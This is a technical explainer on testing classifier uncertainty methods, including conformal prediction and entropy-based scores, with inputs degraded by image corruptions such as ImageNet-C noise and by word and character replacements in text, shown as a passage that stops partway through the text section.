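# Testing uncertainty methods on noisy and outlier inputs made from real text and images

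## Noisy inputs, outliers and the methods tested on them

A classifier is a model that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a paragraph of text, to one of a fixed list of labels. Most classifiers also give every label a probability, but the largest probability is often not the actual chance that the answer is right. A neural network can put 99% on a label that does not fit. Uncertainty methods are meant to correct this problem. Some compute an uncertainty score for each input, a number that is higher when the prediction deserves less trust. Others replace the single answer with a set of labels. The best known of these is conformal prediction, which is backed by a theorem about how often the set contains the true label.

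Uncertainty methods matter most where the model fails, so researchers like to test them on difficult inputs. Because such inputs can be hard to find with reliable labels, researchers often make their own from real data by replacing words in a text, perturbing the pixels of a photograph, or mixing in examples from outside the task. A good result depends on the kind of input they made. For a model that sorts animals, a grainy photograph of a cat and a photograph of a bridge are both unusual inputs, but they call for different responses.

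### What happens to the label

Suppose one model sorts photographs into cat, dog and fox, and another sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The table shows one clean input for each model, followed by inputs that a tester might make from it or use instead.

| | Photograph | Film review | A careful person's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | A cat on a window sill | "A slow start, but the last hour is superb." | cat; positive |
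| Noisy, label survives | The same photograph with light grain | "A slwo start, but teh last huor is suprb." | cat; positive |
| Noisy, label ambiguous | The same photograph, blurred until only pointed ears and a tail remain | "A slow start, but the last hour is" | cat or fox; either one |
| Outlier | A bridge | "Grease the tin and heat the oven to 180 degrees." | none |

The two noisy rows hold degraded real inputs that still belong to one of the task's classes. The blurred photograph is still of a cat, even if a viewer can't tell. A perturbation is any rule that alters a real input, and it is label-preserving if a careful person would still give the altered input its original label. The light grain in one row is label-preserving, but the heavy blur in the other is not. The same perturbation often preserves the label at low severity but not at high severity, where severity is the setting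 that controls how strongly it alters the input. The bottom row is an outlier because none of the task's labels applies to it.

When the original label still applies to a noisy input, a good method should give a correct answer, or a wider one if the model has become less accurate. For a grainy photograph of a cat, the set {cat, fox} is reasonable, though less useful than {cat}. The uncertainty score should rise about as much as the errors do. A method that abstained on every visibly grainy photograph would discard many correct answers.

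For the ambiguous photograph, the method should split its probability between the labels that remain plausible, with roughly half on cat, half on fox and almost none on dog. A confident "cat" is a bad output even though it matches the original label, because nothing in the blurred picture favours cat over fox. Ambiguous inputs are therefore hard to score one at a time, since a confident guess will be marked correct about half the time. Text can also be ambiguous without being degraded. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (Ulmer, 2024) treats underspecification, ambiguity and vagueness as part of a linguistic perspective on uncertainty.

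The model should flag the bridge and the baking instruction or abstain. Spreading probability evenly is not enough, because the probabilities for cat, dog and fox must sum to one, leaving no probability for "none of these". The model might also give an even split for an animal blurred past recognition, so someone who sees only the output cannot tell whether the input was the bridge or a blurred animal.

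Outliers also make coverage, the main measure for prediction sets, undefined. Coverage is the share of test inputs whose prediction set contains the true label, and an outlier has no true label. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, assume that each input belongs to a single class, and coverage has no meaning without that assumption. A tester can adopt a convention for scoring outliers, but the result then depends on the convention. Suppose a test set has 800 animals and 200 bridges, with the bridges as outliers, and a method's sets contain the right label for 720 of the animals and are empty for 150 of the bridges. Coverage on the animals is 90%. The figure for the whole test set is 72% if every bridge counts as a miss, or 87% if an empty set on a bridge counts as a hit. It is better to report the 90% separately, along with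 the share of bridges that got an empty set (75%) and the share of animals that got one by mistake.

Label noise means that the recorded label is wrong while the input is fine, as when a sharp photograph of a cat is labelled "fox". A model that correctly answers "cat" is then marked wrong. Careless changes to an input can also make its label wrong. If someone replaces "superb" with "dreadful" in a review but keeps the label "positive", the new review is clear but its label is false. Labels inherited from a data source carry the same risk. Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, test a classifier of text difficulty on segments from Vikidia, an encyclopedia for children, and from the corresponding Wikipedia articles. If the source alone determines whether a segment is labelled simple or complex, an easy sentence from Wikipedia is labelled complex, and no uncertainty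 method can be expected to anticipate that.

### The uncertainty scores

In most classifiers the probabilities come from the softmax, a final step that turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one. The simplest uncertainty score is one minus the largest softmax probability. It requires no extra computation, but it doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other labels. Entropy, which is minus the sum of p·log p over the labels, uses all the probabilities and is largest when they are equal. The outputs (0.50, 0.48, 0.02) and (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) have the same largest probability, but their entropies, with natural logarithms, are 0.78 and 1.04. The first is lower because the model has nearly ruled out the third label.

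Both scores use a single run of a single model, whereas Monte Carlo dropout uses many runs. Dropout switches off a random portion of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this at prediction time, sends the same input through the network repeatedly, and takes the average or spread of the resulting probabilities. An ensemble takes the average or spread across several models instead, each of which must be trained separately. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) lists both kinds of spread among the commonly used heuristic measures of uncertainty, along with the variance of the prediction under small random changes to the input.

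The spread between runs can matter when their average is uninformative. Suppose four runs on one photograph all give cat and fox 50% each, while on another photograph two runs give cat 95% and two give fox 95%. The average is an even split for both photographs, so its entropy is 0.69 for both. The average entropy of the individual runs is 0.69 for the first photograph and 0.20 for the second. Subtracting this from the entropy of the average leaves 0 for the first and 0.49 for the second. This difference is the mutual information between the prediction and the model, and it measures how much of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between runs.

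That subtraction is meant to separate two kinds of uncertainty, which are usually called aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input itself, such as whether the blurred shape is a cat or a fox, and more training data of the same kind will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of what the model has learned, for instance about animals photographed from an angle missing from its training data. It can be reduced with more or better-chosen training data.

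It would be convenient if ambiguous inputs always showed up as aleatoric uncertainty and outliers as epistemic. Nothing enforces this. The members of an ensemble typically learn from the same photographs, and they may all agree that a bridge is a cat. A different family of scores therefore leaves the probabilities aside and measures distance in feature space. Before the softmax, a network represents each input as a long list of numbers, its features, and inputs unlike the training data tend to land far from where the training data landed. The usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance. With h for the features of the new input, μ for the mean features of a training class and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together, its square is

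(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

and the score is the smallest such value over the classes. The matrix in the middle rescales the distance, so that a step in a direction where training examples vary widely counts for less than the same step in a direction where they hardly vary. This looks like the right tool for bridges. But grain can also move a photograph a long way in feature space without troubling any human viewer, and then the score is high for an input that the model still classifies correctly.

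Comparisons have not produced a clear winner. Khallaf and Sharoff fine-tuned multilingual BERT, a fairly small language model from 2019, on text graded for difficulty in five languages, then applied it to the Vikidia and Wikipedia segments. Macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives both classes equal weight, fell from 0.83 to 0.68. One minus the largest softmax probability did well by nearly all of their quality measures, which surprised them given its poor reputation. They still conclude that softmax-based scores become less reliable when the domain changes or data is scarce, and that Monte Carlo dropout is more reliable in those conditions, though some dropout-based scores varied more between repetitions. On the original data, abstaining on the 10% most uncertain inputs raised macro F1 from 0.81 to 0.85. The study covers one task and one model, and its new inputs differ in source and sometimes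 language rather than being deliberately degraded. It is therefore decent evidence against dismissing scores that take little computation, but weak evidence about how the methods handle typos or image grain.

### Split conformal prediction

None of these scores measures how often the model will be wrong. Conformal prediction converts a score into sets of labels that contain the true label at a chosen rate. The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues first described in 2002, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024). It needs a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a candidate label fits an input according to the model. A common choice is one minus the probability the model gives the label. The resulting method is called LAC, for "least ambiguous classifier", after the paper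 by Sadinle and colleagues.

With α for the error rate that the user is willing to accept, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Train the model and then leave it alone.
2. Take n labelled examples that played no part in the training. This is the calibration set. For each one, compute the nonconformity score of its true label, 1 − p(true label).
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest. Compute (n + 1)(1 − α), round it up to a whole number k, and take the k-th smallest score as the threshold q.
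4. For a new input, put every label whose score is at most q into the set. For LAC this means every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

If k is larger than n, the calibration set is too small for the target error rate, so the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every label.

Say the calibration set has nine photographs, and the scores of their true labels are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.17, 0.26, 0.38, 0.62 and 0.81. At an error rate of 20%, (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the 8th smallest score, 0.62, and the prediction set includes every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. At an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 9th smallest score, 0.81, and the minimum probability falls to 0.19. The next table shows both thresholds applied to invented outputs.

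| Input | cat | dog | fox | Set at 20% error | Set at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 | {cat} | {cat} |
| Grainy cat | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.20 | {cat} | {cat, fox} |
| Blurred cat | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.42 | {cat, fox} | {cat, fox} |
| Bridge | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | empty | {cat, dog, fox} |
| Another bridge | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 | {cat} | {cat} |

The LAC sets are what one would hope for on the animals, but not on the bridges. For the first bridge, the set is empty at one error rate and full at the other, although the model's output is the same. For the second, it is {cat} at both. An empty LAC set is therefore a poor flag for outliers. Sadinle and colleagues point out that empty sets also arise when the user asks for low coverage or when the classes are easy to separate, and they propose ways of filling them in. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a construction with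 a separate outlier score, which returns the empty set only when that score passes its own threshold. This lets the user limit how often the method flags ordinary inputs by mistake, but not how often it misses outliers such as the bridges.

Label noise can widen the sets even if no photograph changes. In the same example, suppose one of the nine photographs, the one with score 0.11, is mislabeled, and its score under the wrong label is 0.93. The sorted list then ends in 0.62, 0.81, 0.93, so the 8th smallest score is 0.81. At a 20% error rate, the grainy cat now gets {cat, fox} instead of {cat}.

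Sadinle and colleagues justify this score by proving that if the model's probabilities were the true ones, a single cut-off on them would give the smallest average set size of any classifier with the same coverage. With imperfect probabilities, the sets may be larger than necessary, but the coverage guarantee still holds.

### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee is that, for a new input X with true label Y and prediction set C(X),

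P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

Statisticians call this marginal coverage. If ties between scores never occur, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the sets are not overly conservative either. A bad model gives large or uninformative sets, but they still contain the true label at the stated rate, however bad the model is.

The proof ranks the new input's score, computed with its true label, among the n calibration scores. Nobody can compute this score in practice, because the true label is unknown, but the proof uses only its rank. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when the new score is at most q, the k-th smallest calibration score. Leaving ties aside, that happens exactly when the new score is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores. If the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to n + 1, the probability of this is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α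 because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With nine calibration photographs and k = 8, the new score has ten possible ranks, and eight of them put it below the threshold, so the probability is 8/10.

The argument also explains why the recipe uses n + 1. With ten calibration scores, a new score has eleven places to fall. For a 20% error rate, the recipe takes the 9th smallest score, which gives 9/11, or 82% coverage, because the 8th would give only 8/11, or 73%.

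The argument only involves counting, except for the claim that every rank is equally likely. That claim relies on exchangeability, which means that reordering the examples doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, so a random split of one dataset into calibration and test examples meets this condition. Angelopoulos and colleagues add that the calibration and test examples have to be exchangeable given the model's training data, which is why the calibration set must stay out of training. Models tend to fit their training examples too well, so calibrating on those examples makes the scores and the threshold too low, and the prediction sets miss the true answer too often.

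Altered inputs can break exchangeability. If someone calibrates on clean photographs and tests on grainy ones, the grainy scores will tend to be higher, so a new score will rank near the top more often than it would under exchangeability. The theorem then no longer applies, but coverage may still be adequate, so the change in coverage has to be measured. The theorem still applies if the same random rule picks a severity independently for each photograph in both the calibration and test sets, because the altered photographs are then exchangeable.

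### What the guarantee averages over

The guarantee that returns is an average, and an average can hide a good deal. Suppose half of the photographs are clean and half are heavily blurred, in calibration and test alike. Coverage of 98% on the clean half and 62% on the blurred half makes 80% overall, and the theorem is satisfied. Angelopoulos and Bates give a starker case with two groups of people, 90% in one and 10% in the other: sets that always contain the truth for the large group and never for the small one have 90% coverage. (The average also runs over possible calibration sets, so coverage with any particular one will land somewhat above or below the target.)

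Coverage can be just as uneven across classes, even when total coverage is high. Sadinle and colleagues consider a single measurement that is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in each of two classes. The mean is −1 in the first class, which contains 95% of inputs, and +1 in the second. The class probabilities are known exactly, so model error cannot explain the unevenness. With the cut-off at a probability of one half, every input gets one label, and a direct calculation gives coverage of 96% in total, 99% for the common class and 32% for the rare one.

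The choice of nonconformity score can reduce this problem. Angelopoulos and Bates note that LAC tends to cover hard subgroups too little and easy ones too much, and describe an alternative called adaptive prediction sets. Its score for a label is the sum of the probabilities of all labels from the most likely one down to that label, so it uses the model's whole output. This tends to even out coverage between easy and hard inputs, but coverage is still guaranteed only on average.

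When inputs vary continuously, no method can guarantee the stated coverage at every input for every possible data distribution and still be informative. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a method with this guarantee must include each label, right or wrong, with probability at least 1 − α at every input. Its label sets are then no more informative than those of a method that ignores the input and returns the full list of labels with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise.

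Computing a separate threshold from each group's calibration examples can provide coverage within a few groups fixed in advance. The groups can be classes, or severities if the severity of each input is known. Testers know the severity of inputs they make because they set it, but it usually isn't known for a blurred photograph from someone's phone. Separate thresholds also require more labelled data. At an error rate of 5%, each group needs at least 19 calibration examples for its threshold to be finite, so three classes at five severities need at least 285 examples. With only 19 examples in a group, the threshold is the group's largest score.

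## Making noisy images by changing pixels

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each usually stored as three whole numbers from 0 to 255 (red, green and blue). A tester can make a noisy image by changing these numbers with simple arithmetic, but doing a step at the wrong point can change how strong the noise is, and sometimes which model ranks first.

### The procedure

1. Take labelled images that the model did not see in training.
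2. Resize and crop each image to the size that the model accepts, often 224 × 224 pixels.
3. Divide every value by 255, so that black is 0 and white is 1.
4. Apply the perturbation at the chosen severity.
5. Clip the result: replace anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.
6. Multiply by 255 and round to whole numbers, so that the values fit in 8 bits again.
7. Save the image in a lossless format such as PNG.
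8. Record the source image, the perturbation, its setting, the random seed and the software version.

Resizing comes before adding noise because shrinking a noisy image averages neighbouring pixels, which largely cancels independent noise. Averaging m pixels divides the standard deviation of the noise by √m. For example, suppose noise with a standard deviation of 0.38 is added to an 896 × 896 photograph, which is then shrunk to 224 × 224. Each new pixel is the average of 16 old ones, so the standard deviation falls to about 0.38/4 = 0.095. This turns the strongest Gaussian noise setting in ImageNet-C, the best-known benchmark of this kind, into something close to its weakest.

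Even a small resize after the noise is added can change how models rank. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image models by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, used to resize ImageNet-C images to 256 × 256 and crop them back to 224 × 224, although the images were already the right size. When they removed this step in May 2022, the top two models swapped places. TensorFlow, a machine-learning library with its own rebuild of ImageNet-C, also corrected the order of cropping and resizing in a later version.

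Most models also expect normalised inputs, with the training mean subtracted from each colour channel and the result divided by the training standard deviation. *ConwayNet* (2026), which tests an image classifier on noisy images, normalises only after clipping and conversion to 8 bits. If a tester normalises first, the noise setting no longer refers to the 0–1 scale. With a training standard deviation of 0.23, noise of 0.38 added after normalisation is equivalent to 0.38 × 0.23 = 0.087 on that scale. Skipping the clip is worse, because a value of 260, slightly brighter than white, can wrap round to 4 on conversion to 8 bits and come out almost black.

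The file format matters because JPEG compression discards fine detail, and noise is mostly fine detail. ImageNet-C's images are lightly compressed JPEGs, so the ones with Gaussian noise also have a little JPEG damage. The clean comparison images should go through every step except the fourth, so that the two sets differ only in the perturbation.

Recording the seed lets someone else regenerate the same images, and TensorFlow fixes the randomness in its rebuild for this reason. The seed should still differ from image to image, because reusing it gives every photograph the same pattern of noise, and the whole test then depends on a single random draw.

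### Formulas and settings

Write x for one value (one pixel in one colour channel) on the 0–1 scale, x̃ for the altered value and c for the setting that controls severity. *ConwayNet* gives the three standard kinds of noise as follows, each applied independently to every value:

- Gaussian noise: x̃ = clip(x + ε), where ε is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation c.
- Shot noise: x̃ = clip(k/c), where k is a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean c·x.
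- Impulse noise: x̃ is 0 with probability c/2, 1 with probability c/2, and x otherwise.

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours:

x̃(i, j) = Σ w(u, v) · x(i + u, j + v), with weights that sum to 1.

In defocus blur, the weights are roughly equal inside a disc of radius c and zero outside it. In Gaussian blur, they fall off with distance in proportion to exp(−(u² + v²)/2c²). A contrast change pulls every value towards the mean m of its channel, giving x̃ = clip(m + c(x − m)). Pixelation shrinks the image to a fraction c of its width and height, then enlarges it without smoothing, so each block of pixels takes its average value.

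The settings below are for images larger than 64 × 64 pixels and come from YAMLE, a software library that includes an adapted copy of the released ImageNet-C code. *ConwayNet* uses the same five settings for each kind of noise and adds four stronger ones, up to a Gaussian standard deviation of 1.20.

| Type | Meaning of c | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
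| Shot noise | mean count for white | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Impulse noise | share of values replaced | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Defocus blur | disc radius in pixels | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Contrast | remaining contrast | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Pixelation | remaining width | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

Shot noise imitates the random arrival of light at a sensor. Before clipping, the noise in a pixel of value x (from 0 to 1) has standard deviation √(x/c), where c is the average count for a white pixel. Bright areas therefore get more noise than dark ones, and black pixels get none. At severity 5, c is 3, so after clipping the only possible pixel values are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

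Impulse noise replaces a share of the individual colour values rather than a share of whole pixels. At severity 5, each of a pixel's three values has a 73% chance of staying unchanged. The chance that all three stay unchanged is 0.73³, or 39%, so around 61% of pixels change in at least one colour.

The contrast setting shows why the rounding in step 6 is needed. At 0.05, the full range from black to white shrinks to about 13 of the 256 available levels. Without rounding, a program could multiply the differences by 20 and recover the photograph almost perfectly. Rounding permanently removes most of the fine shading.

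### How clipping changes the noise

At severity 5, the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.38, which is large on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A mid-grey value of 0.5 goes above 1 when the noise exceeds 0.5, or 1.32 standard deviations, which happens in 9.4% of draws. It falls below 0 equally often, so clipping changes about 19% of draws. A value of 0.95 is only 0.05, or 0.13 standard deviations, below white, so about 45% of draws are clipped to white. The next table gives the distribution of the value after clipping.

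| Original value | Set to black | Set to white | Mean afterwards | Standard deviation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45% | 0.6% | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 9% | 9% | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 45% | 0.82 | 0.24 |

The noise actually added depends on brightness and does not equal the nominal 0.38 for any of these values. The picture also loses contrast. On average, dark areas become lighter and bright areas darker, so the gap between 0.05 and 0.95 falls from 0.90 to about 0.65. Shrinking the picture afterwards would average away much of the grain but not restore the contrast.

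Mild settings have the same problem near the ends of the scale. With a standard deviation of 0.08, clipping almost never affects a mid-grey pixel, but it changes 27% of draws for a pixel at 0.95. If one class consists mostly of animals on snow and another of animals in woodland, the two classes receive different noise at the same setting, which may partly explain a gap in coverage between them. A tester can check for this by subtracting each clean image from its noisy version and reporting the standard deviation of the difference by class. The total size of the change also matters for methods whose guarantee is stated for a perturbation budget, the largest change the guarantee allows. For a 224 × 224 colour image, noise with a standard deviation of 0.38 has a Euclidean length of around 147 before clipping.

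### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

The most common source of ready-made noisy images is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made from the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. It has 15 corruption types in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse;
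- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption type comes at five severities, which makes 75 versions of every photograph and 3.75 million images in total. Where possible, the corruption also varies between images at the same severity, so every image gets its own fog cloud, for instance.

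ImageNet-C is for testing only. A network trained on a particular kind of noise may do well on it without handling unfamiliar damage any better, and the test would then overstate its robustness. An earlier draft, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), ruled out training on any of the 75 versions. The 2019 paper discourages such training and asks researchers to say clearly if they have done it, but allows ordinary cropping and mirroring and other distortions such as uniform noise. It supplies four extra types for development work: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. The same reasoning applies to uncertainty methods, since researchers can tune a score or a threshold to a particular kind of noise just as easily as they can tune a network.

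The benchmark's headline figure is the mean corruption error, or mCE. For a network f and a corruption type c, let E(f, s, c) be the error rate at severity s. The corruption error divides the network's total error by that of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012:

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c).

The mCE is the average of this ratio over the 15 types. A second measure, the relative mCE, first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it compares how much accuracy the two networks lose. Suppose AlexNet's error is 40% on clean images and 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% at the five severities of one type. A newer network's error is 20% on clean images and 30, 40, 50, 65 and 80% at the same severities. The newer network's corruption error is 265/350, or 76%, and its relative corruption error is (265 − 100)/(350 − 200), or 110%. It makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet at every severity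 but loses more accuracy overall.

Hendrycks and Dietterich found this pattern in the networks of the time. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%, and they concluded that robustness itself had barely changed since AlexNet. Some other designs improved on both measures. ResNeXt-50, whose clean error was only one point lower than ResNet-50's, had an mCE of 68.2% and a relative mCE of 88.6%.

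Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps hard types from dominating the average, but it also makes each type's weight depend on AlexNet. If AlexNet's errors sum to 400 points on a hard type and 250 on an easy one, removing 50 points of error lowers the corruption error by 12.5 points on the first and 20 on the second. Hendrycks and Dietterich acknowledge that any baseline would do. A bigger limitation for testing uncertainty methods is that mCE counts only errors. Two very different uncertainty scores have the same mCE if they are computed from the same network's predictions. mCE is useful background because it measures how hard the images were for the network, but the uncertainty method needs its own measure.

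### Choosing the types and severities

Testing on a single corruption type can give the wrong impression of a model. Croce and colleagues report that training networks to resist small worst-case changes helps on average across the corruption types in CIFAR-10-C, the benchmark's version for CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 images. But on 1,000 images with severity 5 fog, three networks trained this way classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network. In their 2018 draft, Hendrycks and Dietterich tried denoising images before classification, but this worsened ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 82.1%. They suspect that the denoising program slightly blurred images that had no noise to remove.

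Researchers also differ on severity. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses only severity 5, following earlier work. That saves computation, but a single severity cannot show whether an uncertainty score rises gradually as images get worse, and the original label is most likely to be in doubt at severity 5. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) draws 100,000 images at random from 19 types at each severity. This shows how results change with severity with limited computation, but averaging across types can hide a failure on one of them.

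Drawing a random severity for each image preserves the conformal guarantee if the calibration images get the same treatment. If the calibration images are clean, the measured coverage depends heavily on the mix of severities. For example, a method that covers 95, 93, 90, 80 and 60% at five increasing severities would cover 84% of an equal mix, but 90% of a mostly mild mix with shares of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5%. Results at fixed severities are easier to interpret, and readers can weight them to match the mix they expect. A random mix makes more sense when the tester knows roughly how often each severity occurs in use.

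Different types of corruption can differ in difficulty at the same severity number. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors because fog, for example, often hides an object more than a brightness change does. In *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in photographs, the effect of raising the severity also varies by type. Defocusing the distant part of the scene degraded performance by 17.71% at the lightest of three severities and 181.89% at the highest, while several other types changed much less from one severity to the next. On average, performance got worse with severity for all 23 types, but not necessarily for every image or model.

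Difficulty depends on the dataset too. *AgroVisNet* (2026) applies five perturbations to photographs of diseased crops. Its model is 99.57% accurate on the clean photographs. Extra brightness reduced accuracy the most, to 90.21% at the first severity and 23.85% at the fifth, whereas the model tolerated JPEG compression and mild blur. *AgroVisNet* attributes the sensitivity to brightness to training photographs taken under controlled lighting. This is plausible, though a comparison with a model trained on photographs taken under varied lighting would test it directly.

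The same severity level can mean different amounts of noise for different image sizes or test suites. In YAMLE's copy of the code, severity 5 Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.38 for large images, 0.18 for 64 × 64 images and 0.10 for 32 × 32 images. The strongest noise for the smallest images is weaker than severity 2 noise for large ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich warned in 2018 that results on 32 × 32 images do not predict robustness on larger ones. At level 4, *iSight* (2026), which tests a model for reading stained tissue slides, replaces 8% of pixels with black or white, whereas ImageNet-C at severity 4 replaces 17% of individual colour values, which affects about 43% of pixels.

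A severity number should come with the setting it stands for and the model's error rate on those images. Plotting uncertainty against error rate rather than severity makes different types of pixel change easier to compare. The plot will show, for example, whether a score rises as much for mild blur that causes no mistakes as for grain that doubles the error rate.

### What newer suites do differently

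Several suites from 2025 and 2026 change the spacing of the severities. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) has 12 types of noise at 20 severities each, which makes it easier to find the point where performance starts to fall. *CrowdCC* has only three severities, but they are much milder. Its Gaussian noise has standard deviations of 0.010, 0.025 and 0.050, all weaker than the lightest in ImageNet-C. Mild noise is a good test of false alarms because a careful person would hardly notice it and a good uncertainty score should barely change.

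Real photographs are often damaged in more than one way, for example when someone crops a blurry picture and a website then compresses it. *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, chains several transformations together to imitate this. It has 35 transformations at five strengths, ranging from barely perceptible to severe but still recognisable, and records the exact chain and strengths for every image. Without that record, a tester who saw a method fail would have little chance of working out which transformation was responsible. Order matters in these chains too, because blur removes much of the noise added before it but leaves noise added afterwards sharp.

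In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) mainly study ambiguity. They alter images at severities 1, 3 and 5, run each altered image through a pool of classifiers, and publish the average predicted probabilities alongside the original label. In one of their examples, lowering the contrast hides a dog's fur and snout until its silhouette could be a cat's. They can also drop every image that at least one classifier got wrong before the change, so that any later disagreement comes from the corruption. An averaged prediction is a better target for an ambiguous image than a single label, but here it comes from models rather than people, so an uncertainty method built on similar models might match it by making the same mistakes.

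Other work tries to tie corruptions more closely to their physical causes. In 2022, Croce and colleagues added 3D Common Corruptions to their ranking because they wanted more realistic images and a check on models that may have overfitted to ImageNet-C. These corruptions use the geometry of the scene, so fog or blur can depend on distance. LAION-C and ImageNet-C-bar also use new types of corruption. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) criticises the usual groups, such as noise and weather, for following the design of the benchmark rather than the way an image forms.

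ImageNet-C adds Gaussian noise to the finished photograph, but a real sensor adds noise earlier, before the camera's software turns the raw measurements into a picture. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) models noise at that earlier stage, with one part that depends on the amount of light and another that doesn't, both fitted to measured camera noise. The camera's ISO setting, which the photo file records, serves as a measure of severity. The camera's software then smooths and sharpens the noise along with the rest of the image, so errors in neighbouring pixels are no longer independent, unlike in the formulas above. To draw conclusions about night photographs from a phone, a tester with access to raw files should add noise to those files and then run the camera's processing.

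## Making noisy text by replacing words and characters

Words can't be changed by small degrees the way a pixel's brightness can, and replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a film review. A tester who makes noisy text therefore has to decide which words may be replaced, how many to replace, and where the replacements come from.

### The procedure

1. Split the text into words and punctuation marks, and record where each one begins and ends.
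2. Mark the eligible words, meaning those that the perturbation may change.
3. Select positions among the eligible words.
4. Draw a replacement for each selected word, or edit its letters.
5. Give the replacement the inflection and capital letters of the original.
6. Put the new words back in the recorded places, leaving spaces and punctuation alone.
7. Log the source text, the settings, the seed and every change (position, old word, new word). Log failed attempts too.

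For example, a positive review of 25 words might read, "The first hour drags, but the last one is superb, and Marta Lind gives the best performance of her career as a tired village doctor." If step 3 selects "drags" and "tired", a thesaurus might offer "haul" and "exhausted". Step 5 then changes "haul" to "hauls" and the "a" before "exhausted" to "an". Without these repairs, the test would measure the effect of grammar mistakes as well as the new words. A program that splits only at spaces would treat "drags," as one word and lose the comma when replacing it.

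Most procedures leave some words unchanged. Stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") have few synonyms, and skipping them often protects negation too, because many stop-word lists include "not". Rawal and Toneva (2023), in *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models*, skip stop words, words of fewer than four letters and words they have already changed. Character edits are especially likely to cause problems in short words, where changing one letter can turn "of" into "if". Testers often skip names as well, because a new name can change the facts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, protect digits and number words such as "three" because changing a number can change the right answer to a maths problem, though they accept that this makes the noise slightly less realistic.

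In the example review, skipping names and words under four letters leaves 12 eligible words: first, hour, drags, last, superb, gives, best, performance, career, tired, village and doctor. "Superb" and "best" express most of the praise. Five random changes among all 25 words would alter 0.4 of these two words on average, compared with 0.83 if the changes are limited to the 12 eligible words. The exclusions therefore make the same number of changes about twice as damaging to the evidence for the label.

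### Sources of replacement words

WordNet is a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, with one set for each sense. Using it assumes that the program has picked the right sense and that the synonyms are interchangeable in the sentence. Rawal and Toneva's example turns "This game is a killer" into "This game is a slayer", using a synonym for the literal sense of "killer". Identifying each word's part of speech stops a noun from replacing a verb, but it doesn't determine which sense of a verb is meant. That is why the dull first hour in the review above came to "haul".

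Another source is a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers learned from the contexts in which it appears. The replacement is one of the nearest words, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|).

The assumption that words found in similar contexts have similar meanings fails for opposites, because people write "a superb film" and "a dreadful film" in much the same contexts. As a toy example, suppose each word has two numbers, one for how often it appears in reviews and one for its sentiment: superb (0.9, 0.3), wonderful (0.8, 0.4), dreadful (0.9, −0.1). The cosine similarity of "superb" is 0.99 to "wonderful" and 0.91 to "dreadful", so a threshold of 0.9 would accept both as replacements.

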